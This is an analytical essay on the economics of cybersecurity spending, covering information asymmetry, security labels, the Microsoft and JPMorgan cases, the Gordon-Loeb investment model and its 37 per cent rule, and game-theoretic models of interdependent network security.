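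Buyers also want features. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging how secure a program was, which federal agencies were supposed to apply when buying software. Vendors produced systems that met the criteria, but according to Hahn and Layne-Farrar, the agencies refused to buy them because they were slower and had fewer features than ordinary products. Perhaps the agencies were right that the extra security was not worth the inconvenience, or perhaps the officials who chose the software would not have suffered from a leak. The second problem is clearer in hospitals, where directors buy the records systems but patients lose their privacy if those systems fail.

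Switching costs make customers less likely to leave a vendor over poor security once they have bought its software. Suppose that moving files to a competing program and retraining staff would cost each customer $150. The vendor can then leave unfixed a flaw that costs each customer $100 without losing existing customers. New customers can still go elsewhere, and a far-sighted buyer would allow for the risk of getting stuck, but that requires guessing how careful the vendor will be in ten years.

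Used-car dealers partly solved the lemons problem with warranties. A warranty costs the seller little if the car is sound and a lot if it is a lemon, so offering one is evidence that the car is sound. A software vendor could likewise promise to pay each customer $100 if the flaw causes a loss. It would then bear the whole $10 million and would fix the flaw even if no customer knew anything about software.

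Standard software licences usually disclaim liability. Large customers commissioning their own software can sometimes negotiate better terms, but Hahn and Layne-Farrar found no such terms for off-the-shelf products. One explanation they offer is that a loss may depend on how the customer's staff installed the program, how they chose their passwords and what their internet provider did, and that a customer with a guarantee might take less care. Even the maker of an excellent program could therefore hesitate to offer a guarantee, so buyers can learn little about a program's quality from a refusal.

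### A label or a tax?

If customers would pay for a fix but cannot tell whether a product has it, the government can require labels, tests or disclosure and let customers choose. People who would rather accept the risk can still buy a cheaper product. A label does nothing for the strangers whose websites go down, because the buyer learns only of a danger to somebody else. Protecting those strangers requires a measure that makes the vendor or the operator bear the strangers' losses, such as Pigou's tax.

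Taxing harm to customers as if it were pollution can make vendors spend too much on security. Suppose a flaw does $100 of damage per copy, or $10 million across 100,000 copies. If buyers already see the flaw and pay $100 less because of it, a tax of $100 a copy raises the vendor's loss to $20 million. The vendor would then spend $15 million to remove the flaw, which is more than the damage it does. Compensating customers avoids this, because customers who expect compensation stop demanding a discount.

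### What people will pay for a safer device

All this assumes that buyers who understood the risk would pay to avoid it. Asking them is unreliable, because people can tell a researcher that security matters without having to pay for it. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to give people a financial reason to answer truthfully. ("IoT", or internet of things, means household objects with an internet connection.) They told 130 Americans that a well-known maker would soon release a smart speaker or smoke detector at $60, and offered coupons for it. Each person worked down a list of choices between two coupons. One was always worth $35 and was for a version with, for instance, no security updates. The other was for a version with automatic updates, and its value fell from $35 on the first line to $10 on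 the last. The researchers promised to honour the choice on one line, picked at random, so a false answer could leave someone with the coupon they wanted less. They explained afterwards that the device did not exist, and everyone received $10.

On average, people gave up about $12 in discounts to get automatic updates instead of none, and about $13 to get a password they could change instead of no access control. That is roughly a fifth of the device's price. They thought adding a second login step to a password was safer, but they would not pay more for it, mainly because it was a nuisance.

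Another 50 people compared whole labels covering five features, three of them about privacy. They would pay about $38 more for the device with the best label than for the one with the worst. They would also pay about $23 more for a device with no information than for the one with the worst label, because they assumed that a maker that published nothing was much like the rest. If buyers assumed that such a maker had the worst practices, every maker except the most careless would gain by publishing its own. Since buyers don't assume this, a careless maker does better to publish nothing. Emami-Naeini wants labels to be mandatory for this reason, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

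I would not lean on the exact dollar amounts.

The three label comparisons are inconsistent, because one puts the gap between no information and the worst label at $23, while the other two imply about $5. The team also counted only people who understood every item on the labels, which ordinary shoppers may not. In the first group, 60 per cent misunderstood "no access control". Nearly all of them thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device, and so mistook the worst setting for a good one.

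Earlier studies of labels used hypothetical purchases. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked people to choose among cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearable devices that differed in price, functions and labelling. People were more likely to choose a device with a label, unless the label implied weak security. With two of the seven labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for premium functions. The label's design also matters. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, surveyed 500 people. Respondents at first expected the most detailed labels to help them most, but moved towards simpler ones once they had to compare products.

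Evidence from the related subject of privacy is mixed. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even modest premiums for more privacy. In their own experiment, 610 people could use an AI shopping assistant that needed their personal data, which might then leak to a pricing algorithm. On average, participants bid more than the theoretical optimum for a label that would reveal whether a later service was safe. When they knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the assistant, the same share as in a group that faced the same financial risk without a leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more of them. A safe provider can therefore gain by proving that it is safe, though real labels, unlike the one in the experiment,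 are not always right.

Only one of these studies used real sales data. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) matched a Dutch consumer association's test results for cameras, printers, speakers and watches with almost five years of sales at a large online shop. A security and privacy rating about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale was associated with 56 per cent more sales, after allowing for price, overall quality and customer reviews. The link weakened as prices rose.

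It is unclear how buyers could have known which devices were secure. Vetrivel and colleagues found no overall relation between the experts' security ratings and customers' star ratings. Some buyers may have read the association's results, or the companies that make secure devices may also be good at making popular ones. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Devices whose product pages gave complete information on how long they would receive updates sold 69 per cent more at the same shop, but the statistical evidence for that figure is weak. Few pages had this information, although the Dutch government had required it for about three years. For the 18 devices where both this shop and Amazon's Dutch site gave an update period, the two periods did not match.

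### Microsoft under pressure

In 2002 Microsoft stopped adding features to Windows for two months so that about 8,500 people could work on security. Hahn and Layne-Farrar report an estimate that this cost at least $200 million in lost productivity. That is about $140,000 per person-year, so the figure probably covers staff time but not any delayed sales. Hahn and Layne-Farrar infer that Microsoft expected to benefit in the long run, which is plausible given Telang and Wattal's finding that vendors' share prices fall when flaws become public. But Windows already dominated its market by 2002, so the episode also fits Moore and Anderson's prediction that vendors turn to security after they dominate a market. Microsoft did respond to customers, but they had already used less secure versions for years.

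The drive changed Microsoft's culture and made Windows considerably safer, according to Duo, a security company. Microsoft's priorities later shifted, it dissolved its Trustworthy Computing group, and customers moved much of their computing to its cloud. In 2023 hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Fortune (2024) reported that they read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and CIO Dive reported that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

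The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2021 to investigate major incidents, published its findings in spring 2024. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, particularly for a company so central to other organisations' computing, and found that Microsoft had given security investment too low a priority.

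The officials' departments were Microsoft's customers, so the harm did not fall on outsiders, as it does with pollution. The US government buys vast amounts of software and employs many security experts, yet these weaknesses became public only after a serious breach and an official inquiry. A small business has far less chance of spotting them in advance. The series of avoidable errors also suggests that Microsoft had missed some cheap precautions.

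Microsoft also earns money from security products. A commentator in SecurityWeek complained that the company used its own security problems to sell customers more expensive licences, the only way to get some important protections. Directions on Microsoft (2024), which advises the company's customers, suggested that they ask for complete activity logs without a premium subscription. In the worked example, a visible flaw cost the vendor up to $100 a customer, but a vendor whose customers cannot easily leave may instead be able to charge them for protection against the flaw.

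*Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), a member's account written days after the Board's critical report, describes a significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security, including a programme called the Secure Future Initiative.

### What large customers can demand

Big companies, unlike a person buying a webcam, can send suppliers questionnaires, inspect their controls and write security into contracts. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, nevertheless resorted to a public appeal in April 2025. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), the bank's head of information security, reported that several suppliers had suffered incidents over the previous three years and that the bank had had to cut some of them off from its systems.

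In the letter, Opet blames fierce competition for leading vendors to rush out features before securing them. Competition can reward careless sellers when buyers can compare features but not security, although economists usually expect it to discipline them. Opet adds that many companies have little choice but to depend on a few leading providers, because vendors often supply software only as an online service. Opet asks for secure default settings and for continuous evidence, rather than annual compliance checks, that controls work. Opet also urges other customers to reject risky ways of connecting outside services to their internal systems.

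An open letter is partly a bargaining move, and this one does not show how much more the bank would pay for better security. Still, JPMorgan would have had little reason to write it if contracts had given the bank what it wanted. Its appeal to other customers also makes economic sense. When many companies share an online service, an improvement that one of them obtains usually protects them all, so each has a reason to leave the bargaining to others.

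### The case that the market mostly works

Hahn and Layne-Farrar accepted the theory behind both market failures but doubted that the failures were large. Used-car buyers now have warranties, certified cars and vehicle-history reports, and Hahn and Layne-Farrar expected independent ratings, press coverage and vendors' concern for their reputations to help software buyers in a similar way. They concluded in 2006 that poor information was a serious problem only for consumers and small businesses, and only for some kinds of software. They suggested that patience might be the best remedy for some users.

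They also argue that leaving flaws unpatched can be rational. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 5,500 vulnerabilities announced in 2002 affected a company. If one administrator spent fifteen minutes reading about each of these 275 vulnerabilities and an hour installing each patch, the work would take about 43 working days. The company might sensibly deal with only the serious ones. However, the same arithmetic favours having vendors remove flaws before customers have to patch them. If 100,000 customers each spend an hour on a patch, one flaw uses up 100,000 hours of work, and the vendor could often have removed it with much less.

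Two decades later, their forecast looks half right. Large customers do press vendors on security, and in the Netherlands the more secure devices sold better. But the expected information is still patchy even where the law requires it, and the Microsoft case shows that large buyers face the problem too.

Dourado goes further, arguing that a company can promise in its terms of service to tell customers about any breach, and that courts can enforce the promise. Customers who care can choose companies that make such promises, while others pay less and accept more risk, just as some people sensibly buy less safe cars. Companies also want to protect their reputations. After a breach of its PlayStation Network in 2011, Sony offered every user $1 million of identity-theft insurance. In a blog post about the paper, Dourado adds that people who want regulation have not shown that market failure exists,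 without claiming that there is none.

That demand is fair, and the evidence on household devices partly meets it. Johnson and colleagues say the lack of updates and unique passwords in such devices is well documented. Buyers in the experiment by Emami-Naeini and colleagues would have paid $12 or $13 more for updates or a changeable password. Unless these features cost more than that to provide, which seems unlikely for a password, makers are leaving out features that their customers would pay for. The lemons problem easily explains this omission, which is hard to explain with Dourado's reasoning.

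Promises also have to be specific enough to enforce. A customer can tell whether a company gave notice of a breach that later became public, but can rarely tell whether it took reasonable care beforehand. Terms of service also protect only the people who agree to them. When the Mirai botnet used hacked devices, including cameras, to flood Dyn with traffic in 2016, Dyn could not have relied on any promise a camera maker had made to its customers.

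## How far below the best level would a firm's security spending fall?

A camera maker that ignores the damage to companies like Dyn will spend too little on security, but the shortfall could be 1 per cent or 90 per cent. The mill in the river example spent $5 a day when the best amount was $90, and the shortfall would have been different if filtering had cost more or less. Economists often calculate the shortfall in security spending with a model that two accounting professors at the University of Maryland published in 2002.

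### When the next dollar stops paying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a website. In their model, the potential loss L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage to the firm if the attack succeeds. If there is a 40 per cent chance of an attack that could cost the firm $1 million, L is $400,000. The probability that an attack would get through the firm's existing security is v. Spending a further z dollars on security lowers that probability to S(z,v).

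Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money reduces it to zero. The firm's total expected cost is z + S(z,v)L, its spending plus the loss it still expects. This total is lowest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, or −S_z(z,v)L = 1, where S_z is the change in the probability of a breach for each extra dollar. If the firm spends less than this, another dollar would save more than a dollar of expected loss.

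In a 2015 report for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added external losses to the model. In their example, L is $400,000 and S = 0.64/(1 + 0.00001z). If the firm spends nothing more, 64 per cent of attacks succeed and it expects to lose $256,000. One more dollar of spending reduces its expected loss by 2.56/(1 + 0.00001z)² dollars, which is $2.56 at the start and $1 when z reaches $60,000. The firm stops there, having cut the probability of a breach to 40 per cent and its expected loss to $160,000.

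Now suppose that a breach costs other people as much as it costs the firm. The firm still spends $60,000, because it bears none of the extra loss. The potential loss to society is $800,000, twice the firm's own, so each dollar of security saves society twice as much as it saves the firm, and spending is worthwhile up to $126,274. The firm therefore spends 52 per cent less than the best level for society.

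### What the shortfall costs

The waste is much smaller than the gap in spending. At $60,000, spending and expected losses together cost society $380,000. At the best level they cost about $352,500, only 7 per cent less. The first dollar beyond $60,000 prevents $2 of expected losses, but each further dollar prevents less, and the amount falls to $1 at the best level. The extra $66,274 of spending prevents $93,726 of expected losses, for a net gain of about $27,500. Even a firm that considers only its own losses achieves 83 per cent of the possible reduction in total cost, because the precautions it buys for itself also protect others.

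The waste grows quickly as the external loss rises relative to the private loss. In the table, the firm's own potential loss stays at $400,000, so the firm always spends $60,000.

| External loss for each $1 of private loss | Best spending | Firm's shortfall | Total cost at $60,000 | Total cost at the best level | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $95,959 | 37% | $300,000 | $291,918 | 3% |
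| $1 | $126,274 | 52% | $380,000 | $352,548 | 7% |
| $4 | $257,771 | 77% | $860,000 | $615,542 | 28% |
| $10 | $430,660 | 86% | $1,820,000 | $961,320 | 47% |

The measured external losses from NotPetya were about four times the private losses. For the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, they were smaller than the company's own losses. If the example's formula held for both, a firm that ignored outsiders' losses would waste more than a quarter of the total cost in a case like NotPetya, but very little in a case like Jaguar Land Rover.

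The shortfall depends heavily on the formula, though, and Gordon and Loeb chose theirs for simplicity rather than from data on breaches. They also analyse formulas such as S = 0.64^(1 + 0.00001z), which gives the same 64 per cent chance of a breach when the firm spends nothing. If private and external losses were $400,000 each, the firm would spend about $30,000 under this formula, while the best amount would be about $185,000. The shortfall would be 84 per cent instead of 52, and correcting it would reduce total cost by 14 per cent instead of 7.

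With this kind of formula, it is very expensive to protect information that is already highly exposed, and a firm may sensibly spend nothing on it. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell part of a business, when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. If v is 75 per cent and L is $400,000, even the first dollar saves the firm only 86 cents. Counting an equal external loss raises the best amount to spend from zero to about $190,000. So the firms with the weakest defences may have no reason of their own to spend anything.

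The size of the gap also depends on which losses L includes. Farrow's *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* separates a firm's own losses from harm to outsiders and from effects that work through market prices. Suppose that half of the firm's $400,000 loss is profit that goes to competitors, like the online bookseller's missing sales, and that nobody else loses anything. The social loss is then $200,000 and the best spending is about $13,000, so the firm overspends by about $47,000. If a breach also does $200,000 of damage to outsiders, the social loss is $400,000 again, and the firm's $60,000 is the best level of spending.

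### The 37 per cent rule

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37 per cent (1/e, where e is about 2.718) of vL, the loss it would expect if it added no security. In the example vL is $256,000, so the ceiling is about $94,000, well above the $60,000 that the firm spends. For formulas as simple as the one in the example, the ceiling is only 25 per cent of vL.

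Suppose the firm stops spending after reducing its expected loss to a fraction x of vL. Its last dollar saved one dollar, a tiny percentage of the loss that remained. If every earlier dollar removed at least as large a percentage of the loss remaining at the time, the firm cannot have spent more than vL × x × ln(1/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. This limit is 35 per cent of vL for a firm that has halved its expected loss, and 23 per cent for one that has removed nine-tenths of it. The second figure is lower because so little loss remains that the firm would have stopped earlier if security had not been cheap. The limit is highest, at 37 per cent of vL, when x is 1/e.

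The argument holds only if each dollar removes no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This property, called log-convexity, is stronger than diminishing returns. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives it as the condition for the rule.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed in 2006 that it does not, by constructing a case in which the best spending could reach 50 per cent of the expected loss. A cruder example shows how spending can exceed the ceiling. Suppose each dollar spent cuts the expected loss by $1.10 until almost none is left. A firm with an expected loss of $256,000 should then spend about $233,000, or 91 per cent of it. Because each dollar saves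 the same amount while the remaining loss shrinks, each removes a larger percentage of what is left, so the formula is not log-convex.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many formulas, and the counterexamples by Willemson and another researcher, Hausken, arise when Lelarge's assumptions fail. Those assumptions can easily fail in practice, since a company often has to buy a whole system before it benefits. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the share a firm should spend. In the example, a fixed cost of $25,600 would add ten percentage points to that share.

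The ceiling also applies when L includes other people's losses. If the firm and others each stand to lose $400,000, the expected loss is $512,000 and the ceiling is about $188,000. Where the condition holds, each extra dollar of expected external loss raises the ceiling by about 37 cents. The ceiling is only an upper limit, though managers can easily misread it as a target. A firm that spends 20 per cent of its expected loss may be spending too much or too little, depending on how far its next dollar would reduce that loss.

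Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets, because it assumes a firm that is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. In the 2022 paper, the best level of spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure when attackers can respond.

### Does the next dollar help anyone else?

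An external loss is a reason to spend more only if more spending would reduce it. The harm that the first tonne of waste would do is no reason for the mill to spend more, because the mill would have removed that tonne anyway. Dourado took this argument from a 1962 article by the economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine and applied it to security.

Suppose that outsiders' expected loss still starts at $256,000 but now falls steadily as the firm spends more on security, reaching zero at $50,000. The firm that spends $60,000 to limit its own losses already eliminates the outsiders' loss too. The best level is therefore also $60,000, and the shortfall is zero instead of 52 per cent.

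The external loss does not matter when the firm's own potential loss is $400,000, but it would if the firm had only $200,000 to lose. The firm would then stop spending at about $13,000, leaving outsiders with an expected loss of about $189,000, even though each further dollar up to $50,000 would save them $5.12. Total cost would be about $315,000, more than double the $135,000 it would be if the firm spent $50,000.

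The 2015 model assumes that a single breach causes both the private and the external loss, so the same probability, S, applies to both. S keeps falling as the firm spends more but never reaches zero, so every extra dollar protects outsiders as well as the firm. These assumptions guarantee that any external loss causes under-investment, so the example can only show how large the under-investment is.

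Assuming a single probability of harm to the firm and to others is reasonable for an attack like NotPetya, in which the same intrusion stopped a shipping line and delayed its customers' goods. The assumption fits a botnet badly, because the precautions that protect a camera owner's bank account may not protect the website that the camera helps to flood with traffic. The shortfall could then be close to 100 per cent.

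Dourado's main concern was infrastructure such as banks and communications networks. He argues that a serious attack would cost their owners so much that they already have strong reasons to take precautions, and that it is not obvious much external loss remains after they take them. He makes an exception for utilities whose prices the government sets. Their security spending may depend on accounting rules and on how regulators calculate their permitted profit, so he would blame any shortfall there on government rather than the market.

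### What firms spend in practice

Dourado supports this with surveys. One, from 2004, found that 63 per cent of financial firms had raised their security budgets over the previous year. In another, 71 per cent of 12,840 executives agreed that a greater focus on protecting data was important. These answers suggest that firms take security seriously, but they don't show that firms spend enough, because a firm can raise its budget every year and still spend half of what it should.

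Dourado also cites Kevin Soo Hoo's 2000 paper, *How Much Is Enough?*, as an estimate that firms *over*-invest, because security earned a lower return than other spending on technology. Soo Hoo himself is more cautious. He reports that the losses then on record justified only the cheapest additional safeguards, and that organisations' reluctance to pursue security aggressively "may have been well justified", but he calls this conclusion "very weak" because it rests on anecdotal data that many experts thought understated computer crime. The figures also predate NotPetya and most of the other large losses described earlier. Firms could also have spent enough to protect themselves but too little once harm to others is counted.

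In interviews, senior executives told Gordon and the other Maryland researchers that they gave little if any thought to externalities when deciding how much to spend on security. The team also sent about 2,000 questionnaires to finance and technology chiefs at some 1,600 large organisations, mostly in critical industries, and got 171 usable replies. The questionnaire asked whether their firms took account of costs that fall on other organisations but not on their own. The average answer was 3.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The midpoint is 4, so on average the executives leaned slightly towards disagreeing, though Gordon and colleagues call the result neutral. Larger firms had higher scores, but these were still low.

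Only about one in ten replied, and executives have some reason to overstate their concern for others. Even so, the answers fit the theory's central assumption better than they fit the idea that firms voluntarily protect strangers. They do not show that spending is too low, because a firm that never thinks about outsiders may still protect them adequately, as in the $60,000 case above.

Firms also do not seem to calculate their own best level the way the model describes. Gordon and colleagues studied four cases in depth (the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that the companies sharply increased spending straight after a major breach. In April 2014 JPMorgan told shareholders that it would be spending $250 million a year on security, with about 1,000 people working on it. That summer hackers stole the contact details of 76 million households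 and 7 million small businesses. In October the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that spending would probably double within about five years, and the following April the bank planned to increase it by nearly 80 per cent over two years.

Yet JPMorgan reported that attacks had caused no material harm to its customers or its results. If $250 million was the right budget before the breach, such a modest private loss should not have justified a much larger one a year later. Perhaps the bank learned that the danger was greater than it had thought, which would mean it had been spending too little even to protect its own interests. It may also have overreacted. Gordon and colleagues found that senior executives often lost their jobs because of major breaches, even though the long-term effect on the share price was usually small, so managers may fear a breach more than shareholders do. Gordon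 and Loeb acknowledged that the original model leaves out conflicts of this kind.

### Why the best level is hard to observe

Finding the best level of spending requires knowing what losses the next dollar would prevent, but firms struggle to estimate even their own losses. In the Maryland survey, executives at firms of every size found it hard to estimate what future breaches would cost them in detection, repairs, lost revenue and legal claims. Finance chiefs, who often control the budget, were less confident than technology chiefs. Losses to outsiders must be even harder to estimate, since the firm has no reason to record them.

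The 37 per cent rule does not avoid this problem, because it refers to the loss a firm would expect without extra security. Accounts show only the breaches that happened despite the security in place. In the example, an outsider who followed many such firms could see $60,000 of spending and an average loss of $160,000, but not the $256,000 that the firms would have lost on average without that spending. Security costs are uncertain too, because some security work is part of technical staff's ordinary duties.

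Comparing firms that spend a lot on security with firms that spend little can be misleading. The Maryland survey found that firms that had recently suffered a major breach devoted a different share of their technology budget to security, and the case studies suggest that the extra spending followed the breach. Attractive targets also have reason to spend more. Heavy spenders could therefore suffer more breaches than light spenders even if every dollar they spent made them safer. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed put security at 3 to 12 per cent of their technology budgets, and that range may reflect different risks, different mistakes or both.

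Even perfect figures on total cost would give only a rough answer, because total cost changes little near the best level of spending. In the example with equal private and external losses, any spending between about $71,000 and $199,000 keeps total cost within 5 per cent of the minimum.

It may be easier to look for particular precautions that firms neglect. Dourado argues that critics rarely name cost-effective measures that companies fail to take, and that ignorance of what works may hold firms back more than weak incentives do. The JPMorgan breach may be an example of a neglected precaution. According to newspaper reports that Gordon and colleagues cite, the attackers used an employee's stolen password to get in through a server where the bank had not added a second login step, which was already standard in the industry. The bank had the money and a strong reason to protect itself, so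 this looks more like a mistake than a decision to let others bear the loss, and a bigger budget alone might not have prevented it.

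## What changes when attackers choose targets and systems infect each other?

Gordon and Loeb's model describes a single firm that faces a fixed chance of attack. On a network, that chance also depends on what other firms do. An infection can arrive from a careless supplier, and an attacker who finds one firm well defended can try another. Firms usually spend too little on security when infections spread between them, but they can spend too much when attackers look for easy targets.

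### Two firms on one network

Economists call security interdependent when one party's risk depends on how well others protect themselves. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and was transferred at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

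The same reasoning applies to two firms whose computers are connected. Each unprotected firm has a probability p of a direct breach, which costs it L, and a probability q of infecting the other firm. Protection costs c and stops all direct breaches but no infections from the other firm. A second breach does no further damage.

If the other firm is protected, protection removes a firm's whole risk, so it is worth buying when its cost c is below pL. If the other firm is unprotected, an infection from it will cause the loss with probability q even if the first firm buys protection. Protection then helps only in the remaining cases, so it is worth buying when c is below p(1−q)L.

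Suppose p is 20 per cent, q is 10 per cent and L is $1 million. Protection is worth $200,000 to a firm whose neighbour has it, and $180,000 to a firm whose neighbour does not. If it costs $190,000, a firm can expect these total costs:

| | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects itself | $190,000 | $290,000 |
| This firm does not | $200,000 | $280,000 |

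There are two stable outcomes, one where both firms have protection and one where neither does, because neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Without protection, each expects to lose $280,000, even though both could be safe for $190,000. Trust between the firms would be enough to solve the problem, as would a contract that commits both to buy protection.

If protection costs $210,000, neither firm buys it, even if it trusts its neighbour to, because protection saves a firm at most $200,000. Each then expects to lose $280,000, although both would be better off if both paid the $210,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises at any cost between $200,000 and $280,000. Each firm is in much the same position as the paper mill, because part of the benefit of its spending goes to somebody else.

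The problem is worse in larger computer networks because an infected computer can infect every other machine on the network, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. With the same figures, a firm connected to ten unprotected firms has a 65 per cent chance of catching an infection from at least one of them, so protection against direct breaches is worth only about $70,000 to it. With fifty unprotected neighbours, that protection is worth about $1,000.

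Sometimes a few firms can change the outcome for everyone, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. Suppose eleven such firms can each buy protection for $100,000. If none has it, none will buy it, and each expects to lose about $721,000. If an industry association persuades four of them to buy it, protection becomes worth about $106,000 to each of the other seven, and they will buy it too.

### Protection that also stops infections

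These results depend on the assumption that protection does nothing against infections from other firms. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, call such protection weak and compare it with strong protection, which also stops those infections. Microsoft's patch was partly weak in this sense because NotPetya could still get into patched computers.

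When protection is weak, each firm that buys it makes it more valuable to the others, so everyone may end up buying it, or nobody may. Strong protection becomes less valuable to the remaining firms as more firms buy it, because infections become rarer. Those remaining firms free-ride, benefiting from others' spending without contributing, much as some people skip a vaccination because most of their neighbours have had it.

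In one of Lelarge and Bolot's settings, an unprotected computer has a 1 per cent chance of direct infection and ten neighbours on average, and an infected computer has a 50 per cent chance of infecting each unprotected neighbour. Suppose an infection costs its victim $1 million. By their formulas, if strong protection costs $100,000, about 81 per cent of owners will buy it, when the best share would be about 86 per cent. Protection and losses together cost an average of $100,000 per owner, compared with about $90,000 at the best share. Now suppose the only protection available is weak but costs just $5,000. If everyone buys it, there are no infections. But nobody buying it is also a stable outcome, and then about 99 per cent of computers become infected.

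Better security technology can reduce the number of people who use it. Lelarge and Bolot found that when protection is mediocre, many system owners have to adopt it before any of them is reasonably safe. As it improves, some owners stop using it and rely on those who still do.

Free-riding by one owner can also push others into spending too much. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, illustrate this with a hub connected to four outer computers. In a simplified version of their example, an attack hits one of the five computers at random and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach. Each infected computer costs $1,000, and strong protection costs $300 per computer. The cheapest plan is to protect only the hub. An infection on an outer computer cannot spread, so expected losses are $800, and the total including protection is $1,100.

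But if the hub's owner does nothing, each outer computer can catch an infection directly or through the hub. Its chance of infection is then at least 40 per cent, so its owner buys protection. Once all four outer computers are protected, the hub's expected loss is $200, so its owner has no reason to spend $300 on protection. The owners have then spent $1,200 on protection, four times the best amount, and the total cost is $1,400. Infections are also rarer than under the cheapest plan, so a low infection rate does not prove that spending is at the right level.

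The hub's special position matters here, because Acemoglu and colleagues find that everyone spends too little when attacks are random, all computers occupy similar positions, and all owners choose the same level of security.

### The weakest link and the best defender

Firms can also depend on each other when they defend a shared system. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to distinguish three cases. The city's safety may depend on the total effort of everyone who builds the wall, on the height of its lowest point (the weakest link), or on the highest of several walls (the best shot). Moore and Anderson give examples from software. Finding bugs depends on the total effort of all the testers, one programmer's careless mistake can be the weakest link, and a good design may depend on a single security architect. They advise software companies to hire fewer but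 better programmers, many testers and the best architect they can find.

In the total-effort case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. Suppose two companies use the same free program, and a review of its code would save the larger company $50,000 and the smaller one $20,000. If the review costs $40,000, the larger company pays for it and the smaller one benefits without paying. If it costs $60,000, neither company will pay for it alone, although it would save them a combined $70,000. Varian reaches the same conclusion for the best-shot case.

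When security depends on the weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because extra work by one party cannot make up for another's neglect. If all the parties have the same costs and benefits, they can reach the best level of security on their own. Raising that level takes equal effort from everyone and benefits everyone equally, so what is worthwhile for the group is also worthwhile for each member. Interdependence alone therefore does not prove that firms under-invest. The parties can still settle at a lower level if each expects the others to make little effort. When their costs differ, the party with the highest costs sets the level for everyone, so adding more parties tends to make the system less reliable.

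### Attackers who look for the easiest target

As Rosenzweig noted, protection may divert an attack to somebody else. Kunreuther and Heal use the example of a burglar who sees an alarm sign on one house and tries the house next door. The alarm makes its owner safer but puts the neighbours in more danger.

Suppose a gang attacks one of ten online shops each year and does $100,000 of damage. Each shop expects to lose $10,000 a year, so none will pay $15,000 a year for protection that the gang can recognise and will avoid. If an insurer requires four of the shops to buy it, the gang chooses among the other six. Their expected losses rise to nearly $17,000 each, so they buy protection too. The ten shops now spend $150,000 a year to prevent $100,000 of damage. If the gang moves to shops in another country, the spending does not reduce the total damage.

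Precautions that criminals cannot see can protect other people as well as the buyer. LoJack is a hidden device that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, who estimated that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack could bring society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost. The car's owner received less than a tenth of the benefits, so too few people bought one. Computer security includes both visible and hidden precautions. Attackers can often discover that a server lacks a patch, but they may not know that its owner is recording their activity for the police.

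Acemoglu and colleagues model both infection between computers and an attacker who sees how secure every computer is before choosing where to strike. Better security on one computer makes infections less likely to pass through it to its neighbours, but also makes those neighbours more attractive targets. If the attacker can switch targets easily, the harm to neighbours can outweigh the benefit, and the owners enter what Acemoglu and colleagues call an "arms race". If switching is hard, attacks are almost random and the owners spend too little, as before.

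Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, links overspending and underspending on security to the type of attack. Hacking and denial-of-service attacks aim at a particular victim, so protection diverts them to other targets and firms spend too much. Firms spend too little against viruses, worms and spyware, which spread to whatever they can reach, because protection also helps others.

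Shim also examined surveys of Korean firms from 2007 and 2008. Firms hit by targeted attacks had invested less in security than firms hit by untargeted ones. Shim counts this as support for part of the theory, but it is weak evidence about over-investment because it compares firms with each other, not with the best level of spending. Attackers may also have chosen firms that already spent little.

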